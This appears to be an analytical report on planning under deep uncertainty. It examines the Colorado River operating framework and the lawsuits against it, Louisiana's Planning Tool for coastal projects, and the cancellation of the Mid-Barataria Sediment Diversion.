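The alternative that drew most on the public web tool protected Lake Powell best, but the Department did not choose it. One likely reason is the size of its cuts, shown in the third column, and how early they would begin. A cut of 4.0 maf is 44 per cent of the 9 maf that the Lower Basin and Mexico are normally entitled to, and the cuts would start while the reservoirs were still almost 80 per cent full.

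The plans rank differently for Lake Mead. In the same critically dry futures, the preferred option left Lake Mead below 975 feet in 49 per cent of months, compared with 56 per cent for Maximum Operational Flexibility and 59 per cent for Enhanced Coordination. Water held behind Glen Canyon Dam can't also be in Lake Mead, so a plan that keeps one lake higher will often leave the other lower. The Bureau's best argument for the preferred option is its performance in somewhat wetter futures, those that resemble the worst decade on record. In those futures, it protected both lakes about as well as the most protective plans did, with average cuts close to those of the Supply Driven plan.

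The Department could defend its choice, but someone who cared most about protecting Glen Canyon Dam in a terrible drought would have used the same numbers to make a different one.

The analysis clearly changed how people could compare the options. In futures that resemble the past ten years, the outcomes differed mainly between taking no action and doing almost anything else. The plans for action diverged from one another only as the river got drier, so an ordinary risk analysis built on recent flows would probably have made them look interchangeable. An analyst could have added a few very dry sequences to a conventional study, but DMDU made searching for them routine and applied the search to fish and hydropower as well as lake levels.

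### What the Department adopted

The Department of the Interior signed its record of decision on 21 August 2026. In 2023 it had planned to adopt detailed rules that would last about 20 years. Instead, it adopted a framework that lasts until 2036, and it expects to write new operating guidelines within that framework every two years. The framework caps cuts to the Lower Basin states' water at 3.0 million acre-feet (maf) a year and limits Lake Powell's annual release to between 5.0 and 12.0 maf. Guidelines outside those limits would need further environmental review.

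The 62 per cent in the table is therefore based on a plausible set of guidelines that the modellers invented, not on the rules now in force, because most of the rules for the decade don't exist yet. The modellers also had to assume that officials would follow these guidelines, under which cuts deepen as Lake Mead falls, up to 3.6 maf including water for Mexico. The Department adopted 3.0 maf as a possible maximum for the states but did not commit to imposing it at any particular lake level, and it did not adopt the reductions for Mexico. If a future Secretary of the Interior hesitates to order a cut that the model made automatically, the lakes will do worse than the EIS projected.

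The framework includes signposts. If forecasts show Lake Powell dropping below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, the Department must consult the states, the tribes and others about what to do next. The simulated manager in the 2012 study responded to its signposts by adding water supplies, whereas these require only discussion. People disagree about whether this is adaptation or delay, but the framework leaves far more to later decisions than any policy the modellers could test.

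The record of decision names DMDU as the approach behind the EIS, but the main reasons it gives for the decision are the long drought, the emptiest reservoirs since 1963, the expiry of the old rules and the states' failure to agree. Falling reservoirs and a deadline would have forced some new set of rules in 2026 with or without DMDU. These reasons also account for much of the framework's flexibility, because the Department says it shortened the period from 20 years to ten in the absence of a consensus. They don't explain the width of the limits, and there is a reasonable case that DMDU influenced that indirectly. The Department says it chose the limits with future uncertainty about the river in mind, and the EIS had tested a plan spanning the same range in futures much drier than any on record.

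### Who takes the cuts

The first set of guidelines, which the Department issued on the same day, cuts deliveries to the Lower Basin states by 1.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028. Holland & Hart's *Interior Releases Colorado River ROD and Inaugural Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the annual cuts at 760,000 acre-feet for Arizona, 440,000 for California and 50,000 for Nevada. These cuts are about 27 per cent of Arizona's legal share of the river, 10 per cent of California's and 17 per cent of Nevada's.

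The three states proposed this split themselves. Without an agreement, the cuts would follow legal priority, under which users with older rights lose water last. The Bureau's modellers had to assume how this would work in practice. Applying the percentages they assumed for the years after 2028 to the same total cut shows how much the agreement changed each state's share.

| State | Cut under the 2027–2028 guidelines (acre-feet) | Same total cut under the modelled priority system (acre-feet) |
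|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 760,000 | about 1,161,000 |
| California | 440,000 | 0 |
| Nevada | 50,000 | about 89,000 |

Negotiators moved roughly 400,000 acre-feet a year of losses from Arizona to California. Lake Mead would be at almost the same level either way, so a stress test of the lake is almost no help in deciding how to divide the losses. The EIS can estimate how each split would affect farms and cities, but it can't determine which of them should get less water.

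The analysis did even less to address the dispute between the two basins. *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River's next 10 years*, in The Fence Post, reports that the Lower Basin wanted compulsory cuts everywhere, while the Upper Basin replied that poor snowpack already forces shortages on its users. The Bureau tested a huge range of river flows but only a narrow range of ways to divide shortages between the basins. The alternatives in the EIS allowed cuts of up to 4.0 maf downstream, but none had the Upper Basin conserving more than 0.35 maf a year on average. The framework provides for voluntary Upper Basin contributions of up to 0.2 maf a year.

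Each group of states had submitted its own proposals in 2024 and early 2025. The Bureau ran preliminary models of them, concluded that none provided a suitable basis for operating the two lakes together, and did not carry them forward as separate alternatives. The modellers therefore helped decide which plans the public would see compared. The decision also gave the losing side something to challenge in court.

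### Nevada and Arizona go to court

Nevada, its Colorado River Commission and the Southern Nevada Water Authority, which supplies Las Vegas, sued on 24 August, three days after the Department signed the decision. They want an injunction to stop the plan. Greenberg Traurig's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* says they are contesting the EIS and the guidelines as well as the decision. According to News From The States, they complain, among other things, that the government failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives.

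This complaint concerns a weakness in any stress test. Even with 1,200 futures, a computer can score only the plans that someone enters. In comments on the draft, Entsminger and Witkoski, writing for Nevada's water agencies, had already asked the Bureau to fully consider the Lower Basin states' alternative and Nevada's own proposal. The Bureau can answer that it modelled the Lower Basin's earlier proposals before setting them aside, and built the Lower Basin's suggested split into the preferred option for 2027 and 2028.

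Nevada's main public argument is about the size of a possible later cut. Galang (2026) announced the suit in *Nevada Files Lawsuit Against Department of the Interior over Colorado River Operations*, warning that southern Nevada could lose more than 70 per cent of its allocation. The Water Resources Research Center puts the worst-case cut at 213,556 acre-feet, or 71 per cent, in *Nevada Sues Over New Colorado River Plan's 'Devasting' Cuts*. That would leave the state about 86,000 acre-feet, less than half of the 198,000 it used in 2025.

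The figure almost exactly matches the modellers' assumptions. They gave Nevada 5.93 per cent of each cut under the priority system, which is about 213,500 acre-feet at their maximum cut of 3.6 maf. The Department stated in the record of decision that it was not adopting those percentages. But it also stated that it will divide shortages according to existing law if the states fail to agree. The percentages were meant to represent that law, so Nevada has grounds to worry about the number even though it comes from a modelling assumption.

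Arizona asked to join the case in October. The state faces the deepest near-term cuts, even after the bargain that spared it some 400,000 acre-feet a year (Heath, 2026, *'Drawing a line in the sand'*). Later that month, the Secretary of the Interior publicly warned Arizona about the lawsuit (Klepp, 2026, *Interior secretary warns Arizona over Colorado River lawsuit*). Klepp reported on 6 November that the government had asked for more time to respond (2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

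The Department must start work on the next guidelines by 1 October 2027. If the states still have no agreement by then, it will have to decide how to divide the cuts from 2029 onwards. For that decision, the EIS provides a maximum volume and a set of percentages that the Department has already declined to adopt.

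## How Louisiana chooses coastal projects under a fixed budget

The Colorado analysis informed a negotiation between states over who would get less water. In Louisiana, one state agency draws up the list of coastal projects and publishes it every few years. That makes it easier to see whether different assumptions about the future led to different choices.

The Mississippi River built much of southern Louisiana by dropping sediment as it flooded and changed course. Levees now hold the river in place, so little new sediment reaches the marshes, while the ground sinks and the sea rises. Oil and gas canals have made the land loss worse. *Planning Tool Approach* (Groves, Panis and Wilson, 2021) puts the net loss between 1932 and 2016 at 4,833 square kilometres (about 1,870 square miles), nearly the land area of Delaware. Marshes weaken storm surges, so the towns behind them flood more easily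 as the marshes disappear.

Hurricane Katrina caused at least $105 billion in direct property damage in 2005 (Peyronnin, Green and colleagues, 2013, *Louisiana's 2012 Coastal Master Plan*). Until then, planners had mostly treated flood protection and marsh restoration as separate problems. After the storm, the state legislature passed Act 8, which created the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA) and made it responsible for both. The agency must write a master plan for the coast, carry it out, and revise it every six years (originally every five).

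Each plan goes to CPRA's board and then to the legislature, and if both approve it, it guides the state's coastal spending. The legislature passed the 2012 plan unanimously. *2023 Coastal Master Plan*, a page from the American Society of Landscape Architects, reports that the 2023 plan also passed unanimously. The votes suggest broad support, but legislators were approving a list of priorities that offered something to every region, and they didn't have to fund it all at once.

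### Where the money comes from

The current plan, CPRA's *Louisiana's Comprehensive Master Plan for a Sustainable Coast* (2023), assumes a budget of $50 billion over 50 years, half for restoration and half for flood protection. The 2012 and 2017 plans had the same total. Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *Louisiana Coastal Master Plan* says the legislature deliberately set the figure to be ambitious but attainable. In 2012, planners estimated that the state could reasonably expect $20 billion to $50 billion, so that year's plan used the top of the range.

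Nobody has secured $50 billion. The state has recently budgeted more than $1 billion a year for the coast, and CPRA counts $21.4 billion that it and its partners secured between 2007 and early 2023. Some of the money comes from settlements over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. St. Bernard Parish Government's *2023 Annual Coastal Report* (2023) attributes many new sources of funding to the aftermath of the spill and to a federal law that shares offshore oil and gas revenue. A federal programme dating from 1990 had provided a little over $1 billion by 2013, which Peyronnin and colleagues say was too little to produce a net gain of wetlands.

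Each funding source has its own rules. For example, a group of state and federal trustees must approve restoration plans that use settlement money for habitats the spill damaged. CPRA therefore can't just work down its list. It evaluates projects in advance so that it has suitable ones ready when money arrives.

### Scoring the candidates

For the 2012 plan, CPRA collected 1,500 project ideas from reports and plans going back to 1998. It removed duplicates, small projects and ideas with too little information, which left 397. For the 2023 plan, according to CPRA's *Project Definition* (2023), the agency started with proposals from the 2017 plan, removed any already in construction or with other funding, and asked for new ideas.

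Several linked models then estimate what each candidate project would do. One set predicts how water, plants and land will change. Another simulates the surge and waves from many hypothetical storms, and a third, called CLARA, estimates how much the resulting flooding would damage buildings. The modellers simulate the coast over 50 years with and without each project, and count the difference as the project's effect.

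This treats each project as if it were the only one. In 2012, the planners assumed they could add up the effects of separate projects and that new marsh would not weaken storm surges. Peyronnin and colleagues warned that the second assumption could lead the plan to overprotect some places. In 2023, CPRA partly fixed the problem by choosing restoration projects for the first 20 years, adding them to the simulated coast, and scoring the remaining candidates again. The 2023 baseline also included some projects CPRA expected to build, including a large sediment diversion that the state later cancelled.

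### The optimization

RAND built a program called the Planning Tool to turn these scores into a plan. Groves and Sharon (2013), in *Planning tool to support planning the future of coastal Louisiana*, describe the aim as the greatest land-building and risk-reduction benefits that a given budget allows, consistent with the plan's other objectives. For restoration projects, the core of the 2023 version amounts to

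$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{p} x_p \sum_{y=1}^{50} A_{p,y}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{p} x_p\,c_p \le B, \qquad \sum_{p} x_p\,s_{p,k} \le S_k \ \text{ for each sediment source } k, \qquad x_p \in \{0,1\}$$

Here x is 1 if the tool picks project p and 0 if it does not. A is the extra land that exists in year y because of the project, c is the project's cost, including upkeep, and B is the restoration budget. The project takes an amount s of sediment from source k, which can supply at most S. The tool searches for the combination of projects that gives the most extra land, summed over 50 years, without exceeding the budget or the sediment supply.

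For flood protection, the calculation is

$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{q} z_q \sum_{y=1}^{50} \left( w_D\,D_{q,y} + w_N\,N_{q,y} \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{q} z_q\,c_q \le F$$

where z is 1 for each project q that the tool picks, D is the reduction in expected damage in dollars, N is the reduction in damage measured in buildings, the w terms are weights, and F is the flood protection budget. The tool also prevents a community's total reduction from exceeding the damage it would have suffered without any projects.

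The calculation can find combinations that a simple ranking by value for money would miss. Suppose the budget is 10, one project costs 6 and gains 9 square miles, and two others each cost 5 and gain 7. The first is the best value for money, but funding it leaves too little for either of the others. The tool would choose the other two and gain 14 square miles instead of 9.

Groves, Panis and Wilson write the two calculations as one sum, but no project or dollar appears in both halves. In this basic form, the tool doesn't need a figure for how many acres of marsh are worth one house protected from flooding, because CPRA makes that trade-off beforehand when it divides the budget in half.

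Planners can also add constraints that change which projects the tool selects. In 2012, diversions had to leave at least 200,000 cubic feet of water per second in the lower Mississippi for shipping and drinking water. Planners can also set a minimum for an outcome such as shrimp habitat, or require the tool to include or exclude a particular project. They can then run the tool again without the constraint to see how much land or flood protection they lose by imposing it.

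### What changed from plan to plan

The 2007 plan was the first to coordinate storm protection and restoration, but it mainly set objectives and broad strategies. The 2012 plan was the first to use the models to set priorities within a budget.

| | 2012 plan | 2017 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates evaluated | 397 | 155, plus options such as raising houses in 54 areas | 131 |
| Budget over 50 years | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
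| Environmental scenarios defined | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Scenarios behind the final choice | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Years in which land counted | 20 and 50 | 20 and 50 | every year |
| Measure of flood damage | dollars | dollars | dollars and buildings |

CPRA chose 109 projects in 2012 and 77 in 2023. Part of the drop comes from a change in counting, because the 2023 plan no longer lists individual projects to raise or floodproof houses. It treats those measures, and some kinds of restoration such as work on barrier islands, as suitable anywhere on the coast.

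The older plans could penalize a marsh that lasted 45 years and then drowned. Counting land every year fixed this, but a yearly total can favour land that won't last, so the tool's designers added a test of how much land would remain in the final decade. The second measure of flood damage addressed a bias towards expensive homes. A levee that saves one $1 million house prevents more damage in dollars than a levee that saves four $200,000 houses, even though it protects fewer buildings. In 2023, CPRA gave the two measures equal weight.

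The clearest sign that the Planning Tool mattered is that earlier efforts had not produced a comparable list. A large US Army Corps of Engineers study, sent to Congress in 2009, presented many options but didn't recommend specific projects for funding. However, an agency can optimize a budget using a single forecast, so we can credit deep-uncertainty analysis only if considering several futures changed the list.

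### How much the scenarios mattered

The first two plans used little robust decision making, although the tool's designers say it draws on that method. CPRA says it chose projects for those plans using a single environmental scenario. Groves, Panis and Wilson describe an "ad hoc" process for handling the other scenarios, in which planners looked at which projects the tool selected in each one and then decided which list to use.

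RAND's researchers had seen the gap early. Groves, Sharon and Knopman (2012), in *Planning Tool to Support Louisiana's Decisionmaking on Coastal Protection and Restoration*, recommended more analysis under different scenarios to make sure that the sequence of projects was robust. They reported that the plan would stop land loss by 2040 under moderate assumptions but would only slow it under less optimistic ones.

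Those two scenarios, which assumed that the sea would rise by 27 and 45 centimetres over 50 years, soon looked mild. The lower and higher scenarios in the 2023 plan assume 50 and 77 centimetres, though some of the difference may be because the later plan covers a period starting about a decade later. The 2012 team had also defined a scenario with a rise of 78 centimetres, but the RAND summary lists only the two milder scenarios among those used to estimate what projects would do.

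In 2023, CPRA adopted a formal procedure in which the Planning Tool finds the best set of restoration projects for each of two scenarios and keeps the projects that appear in both sets. These shared projects usually cost less than the full budget, so the tool repeats the search with larger and larger budgets until they use up the original budget.

An invented example shows how this works. Four projects cost $10 million each, and the state has $20 million.

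| Project | Land gained, lower scenario | Land gained, higher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 5 |

The best pair is A and B in the lower scenario and A and C in the higher one, so only A is in both. With $30 million, the tool would add D to each pair, so both sets would include A and D. Together, A and D gain 16 in the lower scenario and 14 in the higher one, each only 3 less than the best pair. They also have the smallest maximum regret of any pair.

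But the procedure only checks whether a project makes both lists, not how much it gains. If B gained 30 in the lower scenario instead of 9, the tool would still choose A and D, with a regret of 24 in that scenario. Choosing A and B would have a maximum regret of 7. An agency using this method should therefore also check the regrets before settling on a list.

CPRA chose the same levees and other flood structures under both scenarios for the first 20 years of the 2023 plan. A conventional study using either scenario would have chosen the same structures if it had used the same models and budget.

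Restoration choices were more sensitive to the scenario. When RAND's researchers tried the new procedure on data from the 2017 plan, the three smallest budgets led the tool to choose the Central Terrebonne Hydrologic Restoration project only in the high scenario. Once the budget for the first period reached $17.5 billion, the tool chose it in both scenarios. *Decision Framework and Planning Tool* (Wilson and Panis 2025) compared the 2023 rankings and found that some projects ranked relatively higher in one scenario, some in the other, and some about the same in both. So there is decent evidence that using two scenarios affected which marsh and diversion projects were selected, but not which levees came first.

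The plan's expected performance depended heavily on the scenario. Groves, Panis and Wilson report that, without the 2017 draft plan, expected flood damage would rise over 50 years from $2.7 billion a year to $12 billion in the medium scenario and $19 billion in the high one. The plan would cut this by 69 per cent in the medium scenario and 61 per cent in the high one, leaving about $3.7 billion or $7.4 billion a year. Even with every project built, the coast would therefore face more damage than it did in 2017.

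CPRA tells residents that the projects in the 2023 plan should provide benefits "no matter how conditions change". That claim is too strong to rest on two scenarios, because comparing them can't show where between or beyond them a project stops being worthwhile. CPRA did vary other assumptions, such as whether levees hold. By contrast, the Bureau of Reclamation tested its Colorado River alternatives in 1,200 futures and searched for the conditions that made them fail.

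Using so few scenarios limits the number of simulations needed. Scoring 131 candidate projects in two scenarios takes at least 262 simulations of a complicated coast, while scoring them in 1,200 would take more than 157,000. Planners could test a wider range of futures with less computation by choosing a plan using two scenarios and then testing only the finished plan in many more, perhaps with a simplified model.

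The plan also has no triggers that would switch it from one set of projects to another as the sea rises. Groves, Panis and Wilson acknowledge that a strategy that adapted to conditions would probably be more robust. Louisiana relies instead on the legal duty to revise the plan. Every six years, CPRA updates its models and reconsiders the projects it hasn't built, which allows it to respond to surprises that nobody thought to set a trigger for. But it can't undo a levee or marsh it has already paid for.

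CPRA is preparing the 2029 plan, partly by testing what drove the choices in the last one. Wilson and Panis found that the Edgard Diversion would bring more benefit if the state started it in the second period rather than the first. With no limits on sediment, the Lower Plaquemines River Sediment Plan was selected once the budget reached $25 billion. These tests suggest that assumptions about money, timing and sediment, as well as climate, can affect which projects are chosen.

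### What Louisiana has built

CPRA says that between 2007 and early 2023 it completed more than 140 projects, improved 369 miles of levees, restored nearly 72 miles of barrier islands, and benefited 87 square miles of land. These totals begin five years before the Planning Tool was first used, so not all of this progress can be attributed to the tool. CPRA's examples of progress also include the 133-mile ring of defences around greater New Orleans, which grew out of the response to Katrina rather than the tool's rankings.

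The best evidence that the analysis led to construction comes from the period between the 2012 and 2017 plans. Groves, Panis and Wilson say that CPRA used the 2012 analysis as a guide in securing funding and building projects. It then removed projects it had built or funded from the candidate list. But RAND researchers built the tool and wrote this account for CPRA, so a comparison of the 2012 rankings with later contracts would be stronger evidence.

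The gains are modest beside the losses. Peyronnin and colleagues cite an estimate that the coast was recently losing 42.9 square kilometres (about 17 square miles) a year. The 87 square miles that "benefited" equal a little over five years of losses at that rate, and not all of that area is new land.

Independent measurements of total land don't show how much the programme has achieved, because they don't separate the effect of CPRA's projects from that of the weather. A 2011 estimate put losses since the 1930s at about 4,877 square kilometres, while the US Geological Survey's later figure for 1932 to 2016 was 4,833. Land loss may have slowed, or the two estimates may differ in their methods.

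Coastal projects are still receiving new money. In October 2026, the Deepwater Horizon trustees approved a plan for two more, according to DredgingToday's *East Orleans Landbridge and Raccoon Island projects get OK* (2026). The first will use $109.4 million to restore up to 1,320 acres of marsh on the East Orleans Landbridge, which helps shield New Orleans from storm surges. Baurick (2026), in *A shrinking strip of New Orleans marsh helps protect 1.5 million people*, described efforts to restore the landbridge as "on-again, off-again". The second project will put $156.3 million toward up to 410 acres of Raccoon Island.

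That is about $83,000 an acre for the marsh and $381,000 for the island. A tool that only maximized land would rank the marsh far higher, but the island project includes breakwaters and provides habitat for birds and fish, and the settlement money is meant to repair damage from the spill. The 2023 plan doesn't rank individual barrier island projects, so the Planning Tool didn't compare the Raccoon Island project with the marsh projects for that plan.

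## What happened to Louisiana's flagship sediment diversion

The Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion was the largest restoration project in Louisiana's coastal plan. It was designed to carry mud from the Mississippi into the Barataria Basin through a gated channel in the river's west bank south of New Orleans, so that marsh would build up there as it did before the levees. The state broke ground in 2023 and cancelled the project in 2025, after spending $618.5 million of settlement money on it.

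### What the diversion would have done

Operators would have set the gates according to the river's flow. When the river carried less than 450,000 cubic feet per second (cfs), they would have let through at most 5,000 cfs to sustain the new marsh. Above that trigger, they would have opened the gates fully. The Waterways Journal (2022) put the resulting flow at about 25,000 cfs, rising to 75,000 cfs as the river's flow approached 1 million cfs. That maximum is more than three times the average natural flow of the Colorado River at Lee Ferry.

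The Louisiana Trustee Implementation Group's *Record of Decision for the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2023) projects that the diversion's land gain, compared with no project, would peak at 17,300 acres in 2050. The group consists of the state and federal agencies that control Louisiana's restoration money from the spill. After 2050, sea level rise would start to reverse the gain. The model used for the project's federal environmental impact statement (EIS) projected that by year 50 the basin would have 13,400 acres (21 square miles) more land than without the diversion. That was about a fifth of the wetlands the basin would have left, according to a report about the draft EIS on DredgeWire.

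Restore the Mississippi River Delta, a coalition of conservation groups that supported the project, warned that the basin could lose 428 square miles in 50 years without action. On those figures, the diversion would have offset about 5 per cent of the loss.

The trustees estimated the cost at about $2 billion in 2020, and by 2025 it was around $3 billion. BP had agreed to pay $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, including about $4 billion for wetlands and other coastal habitats in Louisiana. The trustees committed up to $2.26 billion of settlement money to the project and left the state responsible for any overrun.

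### Forty years from idea to groundbreaking

The idea of diverting the river into the basin is much older than CPRA's Planning Tool, although the tool may have influenced the diversion's size. In 1984, the US Army Corps of Engineers published a feasibility report on such a diversion. A study approved in 2001 covered flows of 2,500 to 15,000 cfs near Myrtle Grove, and in 2004 the Corps named a medium-sized diversion there as one of five urgent projects. CPRA recommended sediment diversions in its 2012 master plan, and in 2017 it specified one of 75,000 cfs at Myrtle Grove.

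CPRA applied for a federal permit in 2016. The Corps issued a draft EIS in March 2021 and a final one in September 2022, comparing maximum flows of 50,000, 75,000 and 150,000 cfs, each with and without extra marsh terraces. The trustees concluded that the smallest version would build much less marsh than the middle one, do only slightly less harm and save little money. The largest would build the most marsh but cost nearly $1 billion more than the middle version and do unacceptable harm to dolphins and oysters.

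The Corps granted the permit in December 2022, and the trustees approved the money early in 2023. At the groundbreaking later that year, a few months before he left office, Governor John Bel Edwards called the day "a critical turning point for Louisiana's coast", The Lens reported.

### How the project stopped

The fresh water that builds marsh also drives out animals that need salt water. The trustees expected serious harm to brown shrimp, oysters and the basin's bottlenose dolphins, and more tidal flooding in some communities outside the levees. Floodlight's *Louisiana could be out billions of dollars if controversial coastal restoration stalls* puts the cost of measures to offset the damage at nearly $380 million. The measures for fishers included new oyster grounds, better refrigeration on shrimp boats and training for other work. The trustees chose to support the fisheries as a whole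 instead of compensating individuals, which gave the people with the most to lose a good reason to sue.

Plaquemines Parish, where the diversion would have been built, sued the state agency in 2023 over local flood permits that the state had not obtained before starting work. Oystermen also sued in federal court. Construction was still largely halted in October 2024, according to the Associated Press article *Feds press Louisiana on its commitment to a stalled billion-dollar coastal restoration*. The parish later lifted its stop-work order temporarily so it could hold talks with the state.

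Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and began a review. In October, the Deepwater Horizon Federal Trustees (2024) asked CPRA either to state clearly that it would finish the project or to stop spending at once and return the money for other restoration. Landry (2024) replied by questioning the diversion's benefits "in its current form" and asking for talks.

On 4 April 2025, Landry paused the project for 90 days, according to Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Cancels Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion*. Three weeks later, the Corps suspended the permit. Colonel Cullen Jones, who commanded its New Orleans district, explained the suspension in a letter that appears in The Waterways Journal's *Permit Suspended for Mid-Barataria Diversion*. He cited the state's own actions and public statements, along with "new information and potentially changed circumstances".

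The state and the trustees announced the termination on 17 July. NOAA's *Louisiana Moves to Terminate Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Project* (2025) lists the permit suspension among CPRA's reasons. This is rather circular, since the state had helped bring about the suspension. The permit was also vulnerable from the start, because the Corps had originally found that the project's benefits only slightly outweighed its harms, according to The Waterways Journal's *Funding Terminated For Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion*.

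### The state's case

The state had a real budget problem. Gordon Dove, CPRA's chairman, wrote in an article republished by DredgeWire that the project's cost had passed $3 billion, while only $2.8 billion in settlement money was available for it. The Louisiana Supreme Court had also ruled in June 2024 that agencies must pay court judgments for property they take. Seven property lawsuits were pending by December, and settlement money would not cover them.

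Landry's forecast of future costs is less convincing. He expected them to rise by 15 to 27 per cent a year, but also said the price had doubled since 2016, which is about 9 per cent a year. The contract had a guaranteed maximum price, although the builder could ask for changes and was seeking about $70 million, arguing that work had begun with the design only 90 per cent complete.

Landry argued that people paid to stop fishing might leave the trade for good, an objection that more compensation would not have met. Jones cited a projection that three of the basin's four dolphin subpopulations would become functionally extinct and that total dolphin numbers would fall by 97 per cent compared with no project. Brook (2025), in *‘He really turned the tide’*, reported that people in the oyster industry cheered the cancellation.

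Landry also worried about salt water, which moves up the Mississippi during droughts and threatens drinking water. But when the river was low, the diversion would have taken no more than 5,000 cfs, or 2.5 per cent of a 200,000 cfs flow. A stronger objection is that long droughts would keep the gates mostly shut, so the diversion would build less land.

The best technical argument came from a June 2022 report on modelling that engineers at FTN Associates did while helping to design the diversion. FTN projected 4,700 to 8,000 acres of extra land at year 50, which is 35 to 60 per cent of the EIS figure. In a letter to the Corps, CPRA (2025) said the report did not appear to have reached the public or the contractor writing the EIS.

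Much of the disagreement was about how much water the channel would carry. Water runs through a diversion because the river stands higher than the basin. As the sea rises and new land builds up at the outlet, that difference shrinks and less water gets through. FTN recalculated the flow every five years to allow for this. The EIS model, built by the Water Institute of the Gulf, kept the same relationship between river flow and diversion flow for all 50 years. In that model, sea-level rise could drown the new marsh but couldn't slow the delivery of mud. Testing more rates of sea-level rise would not have exposed the problem, because the model's structure left out the effect of sea level on the diversion's flow.

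FTN's results don't prove that the EIS was wrong. An interagency group had spent about a year reviewing the Water Institute's model, and FTN had built its models mainly to design the intake, channel and outlet. But an outside engineering firm had also reviewed FTN's work, and the EIS should have reported a gap this large between the two sets of results.

### The case for finishing it

Supporters argued that pumping dredged sediment into open water makes marsh quickly, but the marsh then sinks, whereas a diversion keeps adding mud. In *The Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion*, Restore the Mississippi River Delta put the supply at 5.5 million tons of sediment a year and argued that no alternative could restore land at the scale and speed needed. More than 30 scientists signed a letter supporting the coastal master plan. The federal trustees, in a reply by Doley, Blanchard and colleagues (2024),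 pointed to six years of evaluation and over 13,000 pages of analysis.

There is good evidence that diversions can build land. The Corps opened one at Davis Pond, in the same basin, in 2002 to hold back salt water. It wasn't designed to capture sediment, yet researchers who took over 140 measurements of soils and plants found that land was building there (LSU, *CC&E Study Shows Landbuilding in Davis Pond, Site of Freshwater Diversion*, 2022). In *Louisiana’s accidental blueprint for restoring its coast* (Baurick, 2026), a boat guide points out a spot where the water had gone from three feet deep to three inches.

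The claim that Mid-Barataria would have sustained itself is weaker. FTN predicted that maintaining its capacity to build land would take several hundred million cubic yards of dredging in the later decades. The Waterways Journal reported the state's concern that maintaining the flow could cost up to $50 million a year. At that rate, maintenance would add $1 billion over twenty years.

Cost per acre doesn't settle the argument, because it depends on when the acres are counted. At $3 billion, each of the diversion's 13,400 acres left at year 50 would have cost about $224,000, compared with about $83,000 an acre for the marsh that the trustees approved on the East Orleans Landbridge in October 2026. The first figure counts only land that would remain after 50 years, while the second counts land present when dredging ends.

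A fairer comparison counts land in every year, as the 2023 master plan did. The coalition expected nearly 5,000 acres within ten years and 17,000 within thirty. Drawing straight lines between those figures and the 13,400 acres at year 50 gives roughly 550,000 acre-years (one acre-year is one acre of land for one year). About $2.4 billion remained to be spent as of July 2025, or some $4,300 per acre-year. Marsh at $83,000 an acre would match that if it lasted about 19 years, or less if FTN's dredging bill is added to the diversion's cost.

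This is crude, and the price of dredged marsh would probably rise if the state tried to build ten times as much and used up the nearest sediment. Still, it suggests that the choice depends on how long dredged marsh survives in this basin, which monitoring could help determine.

### What replaced it

CPRA said it would reinstate an older plan for a medium diversion with dredging at Myrtle Grove, and that the benefits would be similar (CPRA's *State, Louisiana Trustee Implementation Group Announce Termination of Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Funding* (2025)). The Corps favoured this project in 2004. If the diversion's flow stays within the range studied then, it will be at most a fifth of the cancelled design's flow. The trustees had rejected even a 50,000 cfs diversion because it would give up too much marsh for too little reduction in harm, so achieving similar benefits would depend heavily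 on the dredging.

The replacement will also take time. The federal trustees had warned that any alternative they had not fully evaluated in the approved plan would need a new planning process and might not be approved. The cancelled diversion took seven years to go from permit application to groundbreaking.

In October 2025 the state withdrew its permit applications for the Mid-Breton Sediment Diversion, a sister project across the river. Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *State of Louisiana Cancels Mid-Breton Sediment Diversion* (2025) called the decision "another devastating blow". Smaller projects in the area continue. One in the upper Barataria Basin has created 1,259 acres of wetland habitat, according to DredgeWire's *Rebuilding a Louisiana Bayou* (2026). Matching the flagship diversion's projected gain at year 50 would take more than ten projects of that size.

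The termination agreement cut the project's budget to the $618.5 million already paid out. That released about $1.64 billion, which stays in Louisiana for restoration projects that the trustees approve. The two projects they approved in October 2026 will cost about $266 million, which may not come from the released money. CPRA and NOAA were to produce a final reconciliation of the accounts once the closing work was done.

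In July 2026 the state and the Corps agreed on a plan to speed up coastal restoration and infrastructure (The Waterways Journal, *Federal, State Agencies Partner In Louisiana Coastal Agreement*, 2026). By November, Baurick was reporting that Davis Pond had built land by accident and that the state wanted to do the same intentionally.

### What the planners simulated and what stopped the project

| Uncertainty | How planners treated it | Part in the cancellation |
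|---|---|---|
| Sea level and sinking land | Simulated over 50 years | Indirect, through the dispute between models |
| Storms | Simulated for the master plan | Little |
| Effect of a rising sea on the diversion's flow | Left out of the EIS model, included in FTN's | Gave the state grounds to question the permit |
| Construction cost | An estimate and a funding cap | The state cited it as a main reason |
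| Local permits | Handled outside the models | The parish stopped work and sued |
| Response of fishers | Support for fisheries, no payment for individual losses | Federal lawsuit and political opposition |
| Change of governor | Handled outside the models | New administration reviewed, paused and cancelled |

The planners simulated the hazards that would determine whether the diversion worked once it was built, but it was stopped mostly by problems that affected whether it would be finished. These problems were fairly ordinary. For example, Louisiana elects a governor every four years, and two elections fell between the permit application and the cancellation.

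Planners could have tested how the chance of completion affected their choice of project without predicting an election. Suppose, with invented figures, that a smaller project would gain 5,000 acres and had a 90 per cent chance of completion, for an average gain of 4,500 acres. If the large diversion would gain 13,400 acres, it is better on average as long as its chance of completion is above 34 per cent. That threshold rises to 56 per cent if the diversion would gain only 8,000 acres, the top of FTN's range, and to 96 per cent if it would gain 4,700. Uncertainty about land gain and uncertainty about completion compound each other, and a planner who considers only the first will tend to favour big projects.

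Planners can change the chance of completion, though, which they can't do with rainfall. An earlier deal with the parish over permits, or direct payments to oystermen, might have raised it, and the model could have included the price in the project's cost.

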